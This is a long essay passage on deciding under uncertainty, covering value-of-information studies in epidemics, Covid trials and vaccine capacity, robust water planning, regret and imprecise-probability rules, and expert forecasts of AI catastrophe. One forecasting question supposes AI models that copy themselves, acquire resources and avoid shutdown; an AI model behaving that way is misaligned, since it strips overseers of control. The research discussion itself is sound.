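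Sencer's staff had considered and rejected a stockpile. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune, and they feared that air travellers would spread the virus across the country before a vaccination campaign could take effect. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher who advised the government, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but they argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little.

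Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly the states could have vaccinated people after a second outbreak. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that the states could have done it within two months. The actual campaign reached only about a fifth of Americans in ten weeks, although news of an epidemic would surely have brought more people to the clinics. If two months was realistic, a stockpile was probably the better choice. If the states needed six months, the vaccine might have reached people too late to help. Officials could have investigated how long the states needed in the spring of 1976, without learning anything more about the virus.

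The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended formal reviews at fixed points for any health programme that begins on very limited evidence. Sencer replied that the government had in effect reviewed the campaign three times. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the early reviews achieved little because nobody had written down what the plan assumed. The plan assumed that one dose per person would be enough and that no new liability law would be needed. By the end of the summer, it was clear that children needed two doses and that manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. But Ford had justified the campaign only by the possibility of a pandemic, and a pandemic was still possible, so he had no obvious grounds for changing course.

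Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to state in advance what evidence would change their plan, and what they would do instead. Russell Alexander, a member of the expert panel, had asked such a question on 10 March, but nobody answered it.

A legislature could do the same for AI by giving a regulator the power now to restrict dangerous models, but making the use of that power depend on later evidence. Some AI companies have similarly set conditions that trigger their own safeguards.

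### Which unknowns change the choice

During an outbreak, officials have to choose between control measures while scientists are still arguing about how the disease spreads. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) calculates how much settling such arguments would be worth. Its first case is foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection that led Britain to slaughter around 7 million animals in 2001. The paper compares four culling policies under three patterns of spread, one of them estimated from the 2001 outbreak. The table gives the value of the animals lost, in millions of pounds.

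| Farms where animals are culled | Mostly short-distance spread | 2001 pattern | More long-distance spread | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected farms only | 85 | 5,129 | 284 | 1,833 |
| Infected and exposed farms | 55 | 1,901 | 221 | 726 |
| Infected, exposed and neighbouring farms | 82 | 1,162 | 378 | 541 |
| Infected and exposed farms, and all others within 3 km | 260 | 2,538 | 382 | 1,060 |

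(The published table repeats 221 where 378 appears here, but the published averages imply 378.)

If the three patterns are equally likely, including neighbouring farms in the cull has the lowest average cost, even though a milder cull is better under two of the three. Someone who knew the true pattern from the start could always choose the best policy, and would lose £480 million on average instead of £541 million. The difference, £61 million, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

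Shea and colleagues then supposed that vets would learn the true pattern after a month and could change policy at no cost. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to start with the milder cull and extend it if the 2001 pattern proves correct. This saves £20 million, about a third of the EVPI. Expecting to learn more is a reason to start with the milder cull here, partly because culling can't be reversed.

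The result changes if the 2001 pattern has a probability of one-half and the other two a quarter each. Vets should then cull on neighbouring farms from the first day. The EVPI is still £46 million, but learning the pattern after a month recovers less than £1 million of it. Vets would have to learn it earlier to gain most of the rest. Acting and studying at the same time therefore doesn't guarantee gaining much of a study's potential value.

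A study of measles vaccination was more encouraging. In 2010 Malawi's health ministry began vaccinating children under five during an outbreak, found that many older people were also catching the disease, and raised the age limit to 15 in eight districts. Shea and colleagues modelled a similar outbreak and found that if health workers can change the target age within 90 days, they should start with children under five, whichever ages they suspect are most at risk. If they can't, they should start with all children under ten. Changing the target within two months achieved at least 90 per cent of the expected benefit of knowing from the start which ages were most at risk.

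The value of that information depended on how fast health workers could vaccinate. It was most valuable at about 35,000 doses a day, when knowing who was susceptible would have prevented about 10,000 of 84,000 cases. At much lower rates, learning that teenagers were at risk would have been of little use, because a campaign that included them would have taken too long.

During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which began in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people, scientists argued publicly over how many cases to expect. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) tested whether the answer would have affected the response. They ran 37 published models from the same starting point, with 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000. The projections ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases.

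They then tried five measures in every model: reducing transmission at funerals, in the community or in hospitals, getting more patients into hospital, and lowering the share of patients who die. They assumed each would change the relevant rate by 30 per cent. Reducing transmission at funerals ranked first in 22 models and reducing it in the community ranked first in 10, and at least one of the two was among the top choices in nearly every model. Settling every disagreement between the models would have cut cases by an expected 11 per cent. Learning which models had the right structure, such as whether to treat hospitals and funerals separately, would have achieved 82 per cent of that gain, while settling disagreement about the number of cases would have achieved only 12 per cent.

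The forecasts still mattered for deciding how many beds and staff to send, but a health ministry choosing between safer burials and more hospital admissions did not need to wait for them. The assumption of equal 30 per cent effects is a bigger weakness, because some measures are much harder to carry out than others. If health workers could cut community transmission by half while the other measures still achieved 30 per cent, reducing community transmission would be the best choice in 32 of the 37 models. Li, Ferrari and colleagues (2019) therefore went on to consider both kinds of uncertainty together in *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*.

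### Why exponential growth makes waiting expensive

If infections double every D days, waiting t days multiplies them by 2^(t/D). In March 2020, Covid-19 infections were doubling about every three days in several countries. At that rate, 100 infections become 12,800 in three weeks.

In a growing outbreak, each week of delay also does more harm than the one before, whereas each year of waiting in the two-world example did the same harm. If the outbreak doubles weekly, the fifth week adds sixteen times as many infections as the first. Delay can also make the remedy harder to use. Ten contact tracers may be able to contain an outbreak of 20 people, but they can do little about one of 2,000.

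Estimates based on case counts improve more slowly than cases accumulate. Statistical error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so an official who waits for the error to halve has let the outbreak quadruple. Evidence from a laboratory or another country can arrive without the local outbreak growing first.

A short wait can still be worthwhile. *Control fast or control smart* describes simulations in which the number of cases in the first 14 days predicted an outbreak's final size and duration well. This could help officials decide whether to begin emergency vaccination. The argument from exponential growth also applies only if the disease is spreading. At Fort Dix in 1976, the disease had stopped spreading, and officials were acting to prevent growth that might never resume.

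### Doing both during Covid-19

When Covid-19 reached British hospitals, doctors had no proven treatment. Some expected steroids to calm the immune reaction damaging patients' lungs, while others feared that the drugs would help the virus. RECOVERY, a trial led by Peter Horby and Martin Landray at Oxford, randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. Its procedures were simple enough for busy hospital staff to follow. The first patient joined on 19 March 2020, and by June the trial had enrolled more than 11,000 people at about 175 hospitals.

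On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. They had compared 2,104 patients who received it with 4,321 who received usual care alone.

| Patient's condition on joining | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Receiving oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Receiving neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
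| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The difference among patients receiving neither oxygen nor ventilation could have been due to chance, but it gave doctors no reason to treat them with the drug. Giving everyone steroids in March would have helped many patients, but doctors would not have learned which ones. The same trial found that hydroxychloroquine, which American regulators had authorised for emergency use in March, did not reduce deaths. Doctors could treat patients and do research at the same time because they had to choose some treatment for every patient, and choosing at random was little worse than choosing any other way when nobody knew which treatment was best.

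Governments again separated making vaccines from giving them, this time on purpose. They paid manufacturers to expand production during trials, but waited for the results before offering the vaccines to the public. Paying for production this early is normally a poor investment. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan report in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2023) that about 70 per cent of vaccine programmes over the previous two decades failed in clinical trials. At that rate, a government pays for more than three production lines to get one it can use. But they cite an estimate that having the vaccine capacity of April 2021 three months earlier would have been worth $3 trillion to the world, enough to pay for many unused production lines.

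The advice on face masks was more contentious. In April 2020 the World Health Organization said it had no evidence that masks protected healthy people in the community from Covid-19. It worried that the public would take medical masks from health workers, or would feel safe and stop washing their hands. Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues replied in the *BMJ* that governments should recommend masks anyway, because they might slow the epidemic considerably and would do little harm. People could make them from cloth, which would leave medical masks for health workers. Critics objected that a precautionary argument must also count the possible harms of the precaution, which nobody had measured either.

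The two sides disagreed about the downsides of masks at least as much as about their effectiveness. Very little evidence is needed to justify wearing a piece of cloth, but a lot may be needed to justify wearing a surgical mask that a nurse would otherwise have used. By June the World Health Organization was advising governments to encourage fabric masks where people couldn't keep their distance.

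Trials came later and did not settle the argument. A Danish trial of about 6,000 people, published that November, found infections in 1.8 per cent of those told to wear masks and 2.1 per cent of the rest. It could not rule out either a large benefit or some harm, and it measured only whether masks protected the wearer. In Bangladesh, researchers gave masks to whole villages. Glennerster, Che and colleagues report in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that free surgical masks cut symptomatic infections there by more than 11 per cent, even though many people didn't wear them.

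Recommending cloth masks early was reasonable, since people could stop wearing them at any time. But governments mostly failed to learn from the policy how well the masks worked. If they had introduced it in randomly chosen districts a few weeks before the rest, they could have had better evidence within months.

### Preparing before the next pandemic

Preparing before a pandemic gives decision-makers more time once it begins. Surveillance provides the first evidence sooner. In 1976 public health laboratories identified the new virus within weeks of the first illnesses, and the vets in the foot-and-mouth model could learn the pattern of spread in a month only if somebody was recording cases from the start. Standby factories shorten the time between deciding to vaccinate and vaccinating people, which makes it safer to wait for evidence that a vaccine is needed.

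Glennerster and colleagues estimated the value of standby vaccine factories. Their programme would cost $60 billion at the outset and $5 billion a year after that, and would allow manufacturers to produce enough vaccine for 70 per cent of the world's people within six months. Compared with waiting until a pandemic starts and then expanding production as fast as possible, the programme would reach that target about seven months sooner, for an expected net gain of more than $500 billion from the next serious pandemic alone.

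The calculation assumes a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 about once every 105 years. It values a life at $1.3 million, a worldwide average, and discounts future gains by 4 per cent a year. It assumes an 80 per cent chance that some vaccine will work, and that vaccines can prevent only half of the harm. Owners could recover 70 per cent of the factories' yearly cost by renting them out between pandemics. The expected losses from pandemics without any new programme depend heavily on some of these assumptions.

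| Change to the assumptions | Expected losses per year |
|---|---|
| None | $712 billion |
| Pandemics half as likely | $356 billion |
| Pandemics twice as likely | $1,165 billion |
| Severity not capped at the highest estimate for 1918 | $1,486 billion |
| Discount rate of 2 per cent | $2,136 billion |

When Glennerster and colleagues changed one assumption at a time, the programme's net gain stayed above $288 billion across the ranges they tested. Several unfavourable changes together could reduce it further. The gain also depends on the factories working when needed, and some reserve capacity failed during Covid-19 because of contamination.

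Private companies are unlikely to build this capacity unaided. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while one estimate valued the capacity to make one more course a year at $5,800 to society in early 2021. As demand later fell, some manufacturers reportedly began closing production lines. A single country could still gain by acting alone. Glennerster and colleagues estimated that the United States would gain a net $61 billion from its own programme.

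Newer work suggests that severe pandemics may be more common than Glennerster and colleagues assumed. The more recent chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues cites a model by Nita Madhav and colleagues in which a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 occurs at least once every 50 years, and respiratory diseases kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. An older estimate, for influenza alone, was 720,000 deaths a year. These forecasts differ widely, but the standby factories were worth building even when Glennerster and colleagues halved their estimate of how often pandemics occur. A government deciding whether to start building would therefore gain little from waiting for a better forecast, although one could help it decide how many factories it needs.

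## What can be done when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

Planners can look for choices that, like the standby vaccine factories, hold up under very different forecasts. They have the most reason to do this when experts' probabilities are too far apart to average, as they are for an AI catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider those estimates too unreliable to guide policy.

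One way to conduct the search is robust decision making, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed around 2000. They included Robert Lempert, who had worked on the 1992 climate study. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, instead of predicting the future and then recommending the plan that suits it.

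### Finding the futures that break a plan

The method has four steps, which analysts repeat until the people responsible settle on a plan.

1. Everyone with a stake in the decision agrees on the possible plans, the things nobody knows, a model that links plans to results, and what would count as success.
2. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different set of assumptions.
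3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and compare what each version would cost and protect.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California, tried this in 2007. Its existing plan relied on using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures up to 2030. In nearly 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate, which the agency counted as a failure.

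Only three of the six uncertain factors mattered. They did serious damage only in combination, when rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the amount of rain reaching the groundwater dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could then work out which extra measures it needed at once and which could wait.

| Plan | Futures in which it cost too much |
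|---|---|
| Original plan, with a fixed schedule | Nearly 120 of 200 |
| Same plan, with a check every five years and extra measures if supply falls too far behind demand | About 30 |
| Plan the agency chose, with the same checks and some extra recycling and water storage at once | 25 |

Most of the improvement came from the checks every five years, although the agency would do nothing different in the first few years. The simulated agency always responded when supply fell behind, but a real agency's customers might refuse to pay.

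### Planning for a drier Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people across seven American states. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs its largest dams, reports that scientists have no agreed way to assign probabilities to the river's future flow. In 2012 the Bureau and the seven states completed a study that tested the river's management in 23,508 possible futures, which combined different river flows, water demands and operating rules.

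The southern states were likely to run short of water if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was also an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. Such conditions were already in the historical record, so the states had reason to prepare regardless of what they thought of climate forecasts.

The modellers then tested plans that changed with conditions. Each year a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the two main reservoirs, and the river's flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set values, the manager added the next most cost-effective measure from a list that included conservation, recycling and desalination. In futures where the river was shrinking, the plans that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year.

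These plans avoided the worst mistakes of the two simpler policies, adding nothing and building everything regardless. But they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because a few dry years may be a passing drought or the start of a lasting decline. Later work found that if the chance of a severe decline was about 30 per cent, probably none of the listed measures would be enough, and the states would need to consider bigger changes such as water markets.

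The analysis did not bring the states to an agreement. Simulations could show them how much water they might have to save, but the states still had to decide who would give it up. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), two decades of measures had not been enough to stop the reservoirs from falling, and four years of talks had produced no consensus on long-term rules. The government therefore proposed a ten-year framework, from 2027 to 2036, instead of rules lasting about twenty years.

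### Choosing the smallest possible regret

The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have. Applying the rule does not require a probability that the danger is real.

To illustrate with the two-world example, suppose again that the study costs 1 and that d, the share of the benefit lost by waiting, and f, the share of the cost already spent, are both 0.25. The best choice is to mitigate at once if the danger is real, for a total cost of 35, and to do nothing if it isn't, which costs 0.

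If the danger is real, someone who studies first has an 80 per cent chance of getting an alarm, and her total loss is then 56. If the study misses the danger, her loss is 101. Her average loss is 65, which is 30 more than with the best choice, so her regret is 30. The other regrets are calculated the same way.

| Order | Regret if the danger is real | Regret if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
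| Do nothing | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Study first | 30 | 4 | 30 |
| Act at once | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Do both | 14.75 | 7 | 14.75 |

Doing both wins, but by too small a margin to guide the decision. Acting immediately would win if the study cost more than 1.25, if more than a third of the safeguard's cost was spent before the study's result came in, or if the study missed 21 per cent of real dangers instead of 20.

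The rule also sets a much lower limit on d for studying first than the earlier calculation did. With a 0.2 probability of danger, studying first cost less than acting at once as long as d was below 0.47. Under minimax regret, d has to be below about 0.016, because the rule ignores how likely the danger is to be imaginary. It would produce the same table for a danger with a one-in-a-million chance of being real, so applying it to every conceivable catastrophe would soon become unaffordable.

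The table also still depends on one probability, the study's 80 per cent accuracy. If nobody can trust that figure either, the regrets to compare are those that follow a missed danger, which are 66 for studying first and 69.75 for doing both. Acting at once never produces a regret above 15, so it is easily the best option by this measure.

### A range instead of a number

Few people are completely ignorant of the odds. Someone who can't name one probability may still be willing to give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. They can then use the two-world example to work out how likely the danger would have to be for each order of research and action to have the lowest expected loss.

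| Probability that the danger is real | Order with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Do nothing |
| 0.10 to 0.16 | Study first |
| 0.16 to 0.35 | Do both |
| Above 0.35 | Act at once |

Two experts who put the probability at 0.2 and 0.3 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because each should favour doing both. If their estimates are 0.05 and 0.5, the disagreement matters. This table is more useful than the minimax regret verdict because it shows how precise the decision maker's estimate has to be.

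If her range runs from 0.05 to 0.5, she needs another rule. Under a cautious rule, she chooses the option with the best expected result at the least favourable probability in her range. At that probability, 0.5, acting at once costs 25 and doing both costs about 28, so she acts at once. Under a permissive rule, she may choose any option unless another has a better expected result at every probability in the range. This excludes none of the four orders, because each is best somewhere in the range.

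Some decision rules, including the cautious rule, can lead someone to pay to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele demonstrate this with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will be drawn from. A gambler can bet that the marble will be black, winning 3 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong.

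Before she learns anything, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average and she takes it. Suppose someone then offers to tell her which urn the coin has picked. That urn might hold ten black marbles or none, so once she knows which it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the average value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. A cautious gambler refuses such a bet. She can foresee that she will refuse whichever urn it is, so she would pay almost 1 not to be told.

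Bradley and Steele consider it irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, so they prefer the permissive rule, which sometimes allows a person to avoid free evidence but never requires them to. This makes the result less damaging to imprecise probabilities, but the rule often gives little guidance.

The example depends on unusual evidence, which identifies the urn but not its contents. A gambler who could draw a few marbles from the chosen urn would learn something useful. Likewise, a regulator gains little from learning which of two training methods a company used if nobody knows how dangerous either is, and would do better to spend the money testing the resulting model.

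### Deciding when to decide again

A plan that changes with conditions needs a timetable. In adaptive pathways planning, planners set out a sequence of measures, estimate how much change each can withstand, and work out when they would have to move to the next. They also choose what to keep measuring, called signposts, and set a trigger for each.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, uses this approach to protect London from tidal floods. The Thames Barrier has protected the city since 1982, but the sea will eventually rise too high for it. The planners considered rises of up to 2.7 metres by 2100, although they thought less than a metre much more likely. Building for the extreme case at once could have wasted billions of pounds, so they chose to maintain and improve the existing defences first, and to decide later between further improvements and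 a new barrier.

The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier has to close. It reviews the whole plan about every ten years. After the first full review, in 2023, it brought forward the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It now intends to choose the long-term option by 2040, so the new defences can be ready by 2070.

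The gap between 2040 and 2070 exists because a trigger has to leave enough time to put the next measure in place. Suppose the existing defences could cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and replacing them would take 30 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work must start once it has risen 30 centimetres. At 1.5 centimetres a year, work must start after a rise of 15 centimetres. At 2 centimetres a year, work must start immediately, because waiting for any trigger would leave too little time.

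AI could resemble the last case if a dangerous ability can appear within months and the response takes years to prepare. A government would then have to prepare the response before the signpost changed.

### What is left for research to do

Value-of-information formulas need probabilities to estimate how much a study is worth. Robust decision making can't estimate that, but it can show which unknowns are worth studying, because most of them turn out not to affect the choice.

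In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a programme in which the government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities to see when the programme would save taxpayers money. Lempert, Popper and colleagues report that the answer depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. They would have reached the opposite conclusion with almost any other assumption.

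More research on the other 15 quantities would have done little to help Congress decide. Research might have improved the estimate of large attacks, but no study could have revealed what politicians would do after a future disaster.

The method can also make a scientific question easier. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) gives a simplified example based on Boston's reservoirs, in which planners want to meet the city's demand for water with 95 per cent reliability. They calculate which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the system below that standard. Climate scientists then only have to estimate how likely those combinations are, which is much easier than forecasting Boston's climate in detail. The drawback is that the method counts 94 per cent reliability as a failure, just as it does 50 per cent.

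In the two-world example, the largest regrets depend heavily on how often the study misses the danger, but not on how likely the danger is. A funder who reasoned this way about AI would first pay to find out how often a dangerous model can pass the tests, and could leave a better estimate of the probability of catastrophe for later.

In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the aim as managing uncertainty through the choice of action, rather than relying on science to remove all of it. A plan with triggers still needs research, because somebody has to keep measuring the signposts for as long as the plan lasts.

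### Is a robust choice a good choice?

RAND's researchers usually recommend a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures over one that is ideal for a single forecast. Philosophers call this rule "robust satisficing". In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether it is sound for decisions about long-term threats, including AI.

One of their worries is that it brings probabilities back in implicitly. An analyst who prefers the plan that succeeds in more futures has to count futures, and counting each one once amounts to treating them as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that analysts who count plausible probability estimates instead may avoid this problem. If no single estimate is the correct one, counting them does not mean assigning each a chance of being correct. They aren't sure this will persuade people, and it doesn't help an analyst who counts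 futures, because exactly one future will happen.

The choice of futures can therefore affect the result as much as a choice of probabilities would. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how analysts selected 400 possible sequences of river flow for comparing new operating rules on the Colorado. Half came from three existing collections. The analysts chose the rest with an algorithm that looks for sequences as different as possible from those already selected. Before applying it to the largest collection, of 5,600 sequences, they removed 996 as too wet to be credible.

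In about half of the final 400, the river's average flow was lower than its average since 1988. These choices are defensible for testing a system that is already short of water. But if a set of rules succeeds in 60 per cent of these futures, that doesn't mean it has a 60 per cent chance of success. Shortages would probably have looked rarer if the analysts had kept the 996 wet sequences.

Helgeson's partial reply is that these methods are mainly for structuring a decision, before anyone applies a rule for choosing. A water manager can use the finding that her plan fails in an eight-year drought without knowing what share of futures contain one. This reply works less well if the analysts have left out a whole kind of future, as chemists did when they failed to anticipate the ozone hole.

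Mogensen and Thorstad's best argument for settling for a plan that is good enough comes from voting theory, with each plausible probability estimate treated as a voter. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40 per cent want a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, the majority may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40 per cent. The majority can avoid this if voters may approve every policy they find acceptable, and judging plans by whether they are good enough works the same way. Mogensen and Thorstad caution that other voting systems might do even better without a standard of "good enough".

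They argue against defining "good enough" by regret, as RAND's researchers often do, because adding an option that nobody chooses can then change the order of the others. Suppose the two-world example also included a stronger safeguard that costs 30 and prevents all the damage. Its largest regret is 30, so it would not be chosen. But it reduces the lowest possible cost if the danger is real from 35 to 30, which raises the largest regret from doing both from 14.75 to 19.75. The largest regret from acting at once with the original safeguard is still 15, so that option now ranks first.

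Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, nobody's regret would be large, but it would still be a catastrophe. However, which options are acceptable depends on where the standard is set. If society can bear a total cost of at most 50 in either world, acting at once and doing both are acceptable. If the limit is 45, doing both is not.

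There is also little evidence that these methods lead to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods are too new, and the plans too long-term, to have a track record. In the Inland Empire study, the fall from nearly 120 failures to 25 happened in a simulation.

### How far the methods have reached AI

Nobody appears to have published a full study for AI that runs several policies through thousands of futures and reports where each fails. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how researchers could attempt one. The second part suggests simulating developers, regulators and the public as separate actors. The simulations would vary unknowns such as the number of secret laboratories and the computing power a very advanced system would need, and would test policies such as licensing and monitoring computer chips.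 The author describes the examples as rough and preliminary and reports no results.

Lempert (2025) makes a general case for the methods in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*. He argues that relying on predictions in a quickly changing world can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. The paper is about the growth of human activity since about 1950 and its effects on the planet, and its abstract does not mention AI.

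The main obstacle to a full study is the lack of a suitable model. The Colorado planners had a month-by-month simulation of 12 reservoirs, and engineers knew each one's operating rules. No comparable model shows how a licensing law would affect the chance of an AI catastrophe. Robust decision making is meant to show what follows from each set of assumptions, so it does not require a model that predicts well. But when experts disagree even about how the danger would arise, analysts need several rival models, as researchers had when they compared 37 models of Ebola.

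A narrower study of one dangerous ability would be easier. Analysts could vary their assumptions about how often tests miss the ability, how quickly it spreads to models anyone can download, and how long defenders need to prepare. They could then find the combinations in which waiting for a failed test before acting leaves defenders too little time.

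## How much can research settle about AI risk, and how soon?

Waiting for a failed test before acting makes sense only if tests and other research can change people's minds in time. The main measurements of how much people expect to learn about AI risk come from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute ran them when AI models were far weaker than today's, but they are still the most detailed record of what evidence people said would change their minds.

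In an earlier tournament, which the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

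### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many recommended by staff at the project's funder. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the forecasts don't show what experts in general believe.

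Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
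| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring, not to anything the sceptics had told them. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. This outcome is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted.

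### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's forecasts, most of them by 2030. They turned the best ideas into precise questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the pair of participants whose result was the median for all 121 possible pairs.

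| | Sceptic's forecast | Concerned participant's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic gave the finding a 15 per cent chance and the concerned participant 31.5 per cent. The organisers combined these into about 22 per cent. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues preferred, learning the answer would remove 5.35 per cent of the disagreement.

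Even that small figure needs care, because by the concerned participant's own probabilities the expected gap doesn't shrink at all. If she reasons consistently, she can't expect new evidence to move her forecast in a particular direction on average. The expected gap shrinks only if the finding is less likely than she thinks. If evaluators do find the abilities, this pair will end up 7.6 points further apart than they began.

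Many popular topics turned out to be uninformative. The median member of each group would not change their forecast on learning whether the United States would require companies to test AI systems before deployment, or whether its economy would grow by 4 per cent a year until 2030. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, these were other superforecasters. For the concerned group, they were leading researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If those researchers became less worried, the median sceptic's forecast would not change.

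People were also unsure what some evidence would mean. One question was about two hypothetical AI disasters by 2030, the second of which killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion of damage. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe after such events was 37 per cent when they had ten minutes to think, but 17 per cent when they had an hour, which was below where they had started. A disaster would show that AI was dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into controlling it, which the Forecasting Research Institute gave as the main reason for the lower figure. If a government waits for a disaster to settle the argument, experts might therefore still disagree about whether the risk had risen or fallen.

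### Scoring a question

Both studies score a question by how far its answer is expected to move a forecast. Let q be someone's current probability of catastrophe and p her probability after learning the answer. The size of the change is

K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If c is the event in question, the score is

P(c) × K(p if c happens, q) + P(not c) × K(p if c doesn't happen, q)

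A question gets a low score if it asks about an event that would greatly change her forecast but almost certainly won't happen. The highest possible score is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), for a question whose answer reveals whether the catastrophe will occur. Dividing a question's score by that maximum gives the share of her uncertainty that she can expect the answer to remove.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28 per cent, and otherwise she will lower it to 15.7 per cent. With logarithms to base 10, the question of whether AI will show this ability by 2030 scores 0.0045 out of a possible 0.217, or about 2 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues count that as a relatively good question.

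The institute calls this score "value of information", but it differs from the EVSI, the expected value of a fallible study, because it includes no actions or losses. For someone who starts at 0.6 in the two-world example, the study that is right 80 per cent of the time would remove about 28 per cent of her uncertainty, but its EVSI would still be zero. A high score therefore doesn't show that the answer would change anyone's decision.

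### Seventy-five questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each to find better questions. Interviewees first estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They then named an event, perhaps by 2030, that would change their estimate, and a later event that would change it again. The answers form a tree diagram with a new probability at the end of each branch.

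The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact conditions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. The final comparison covered 13 questions from the interviews and 10 of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all 10 popular ones.

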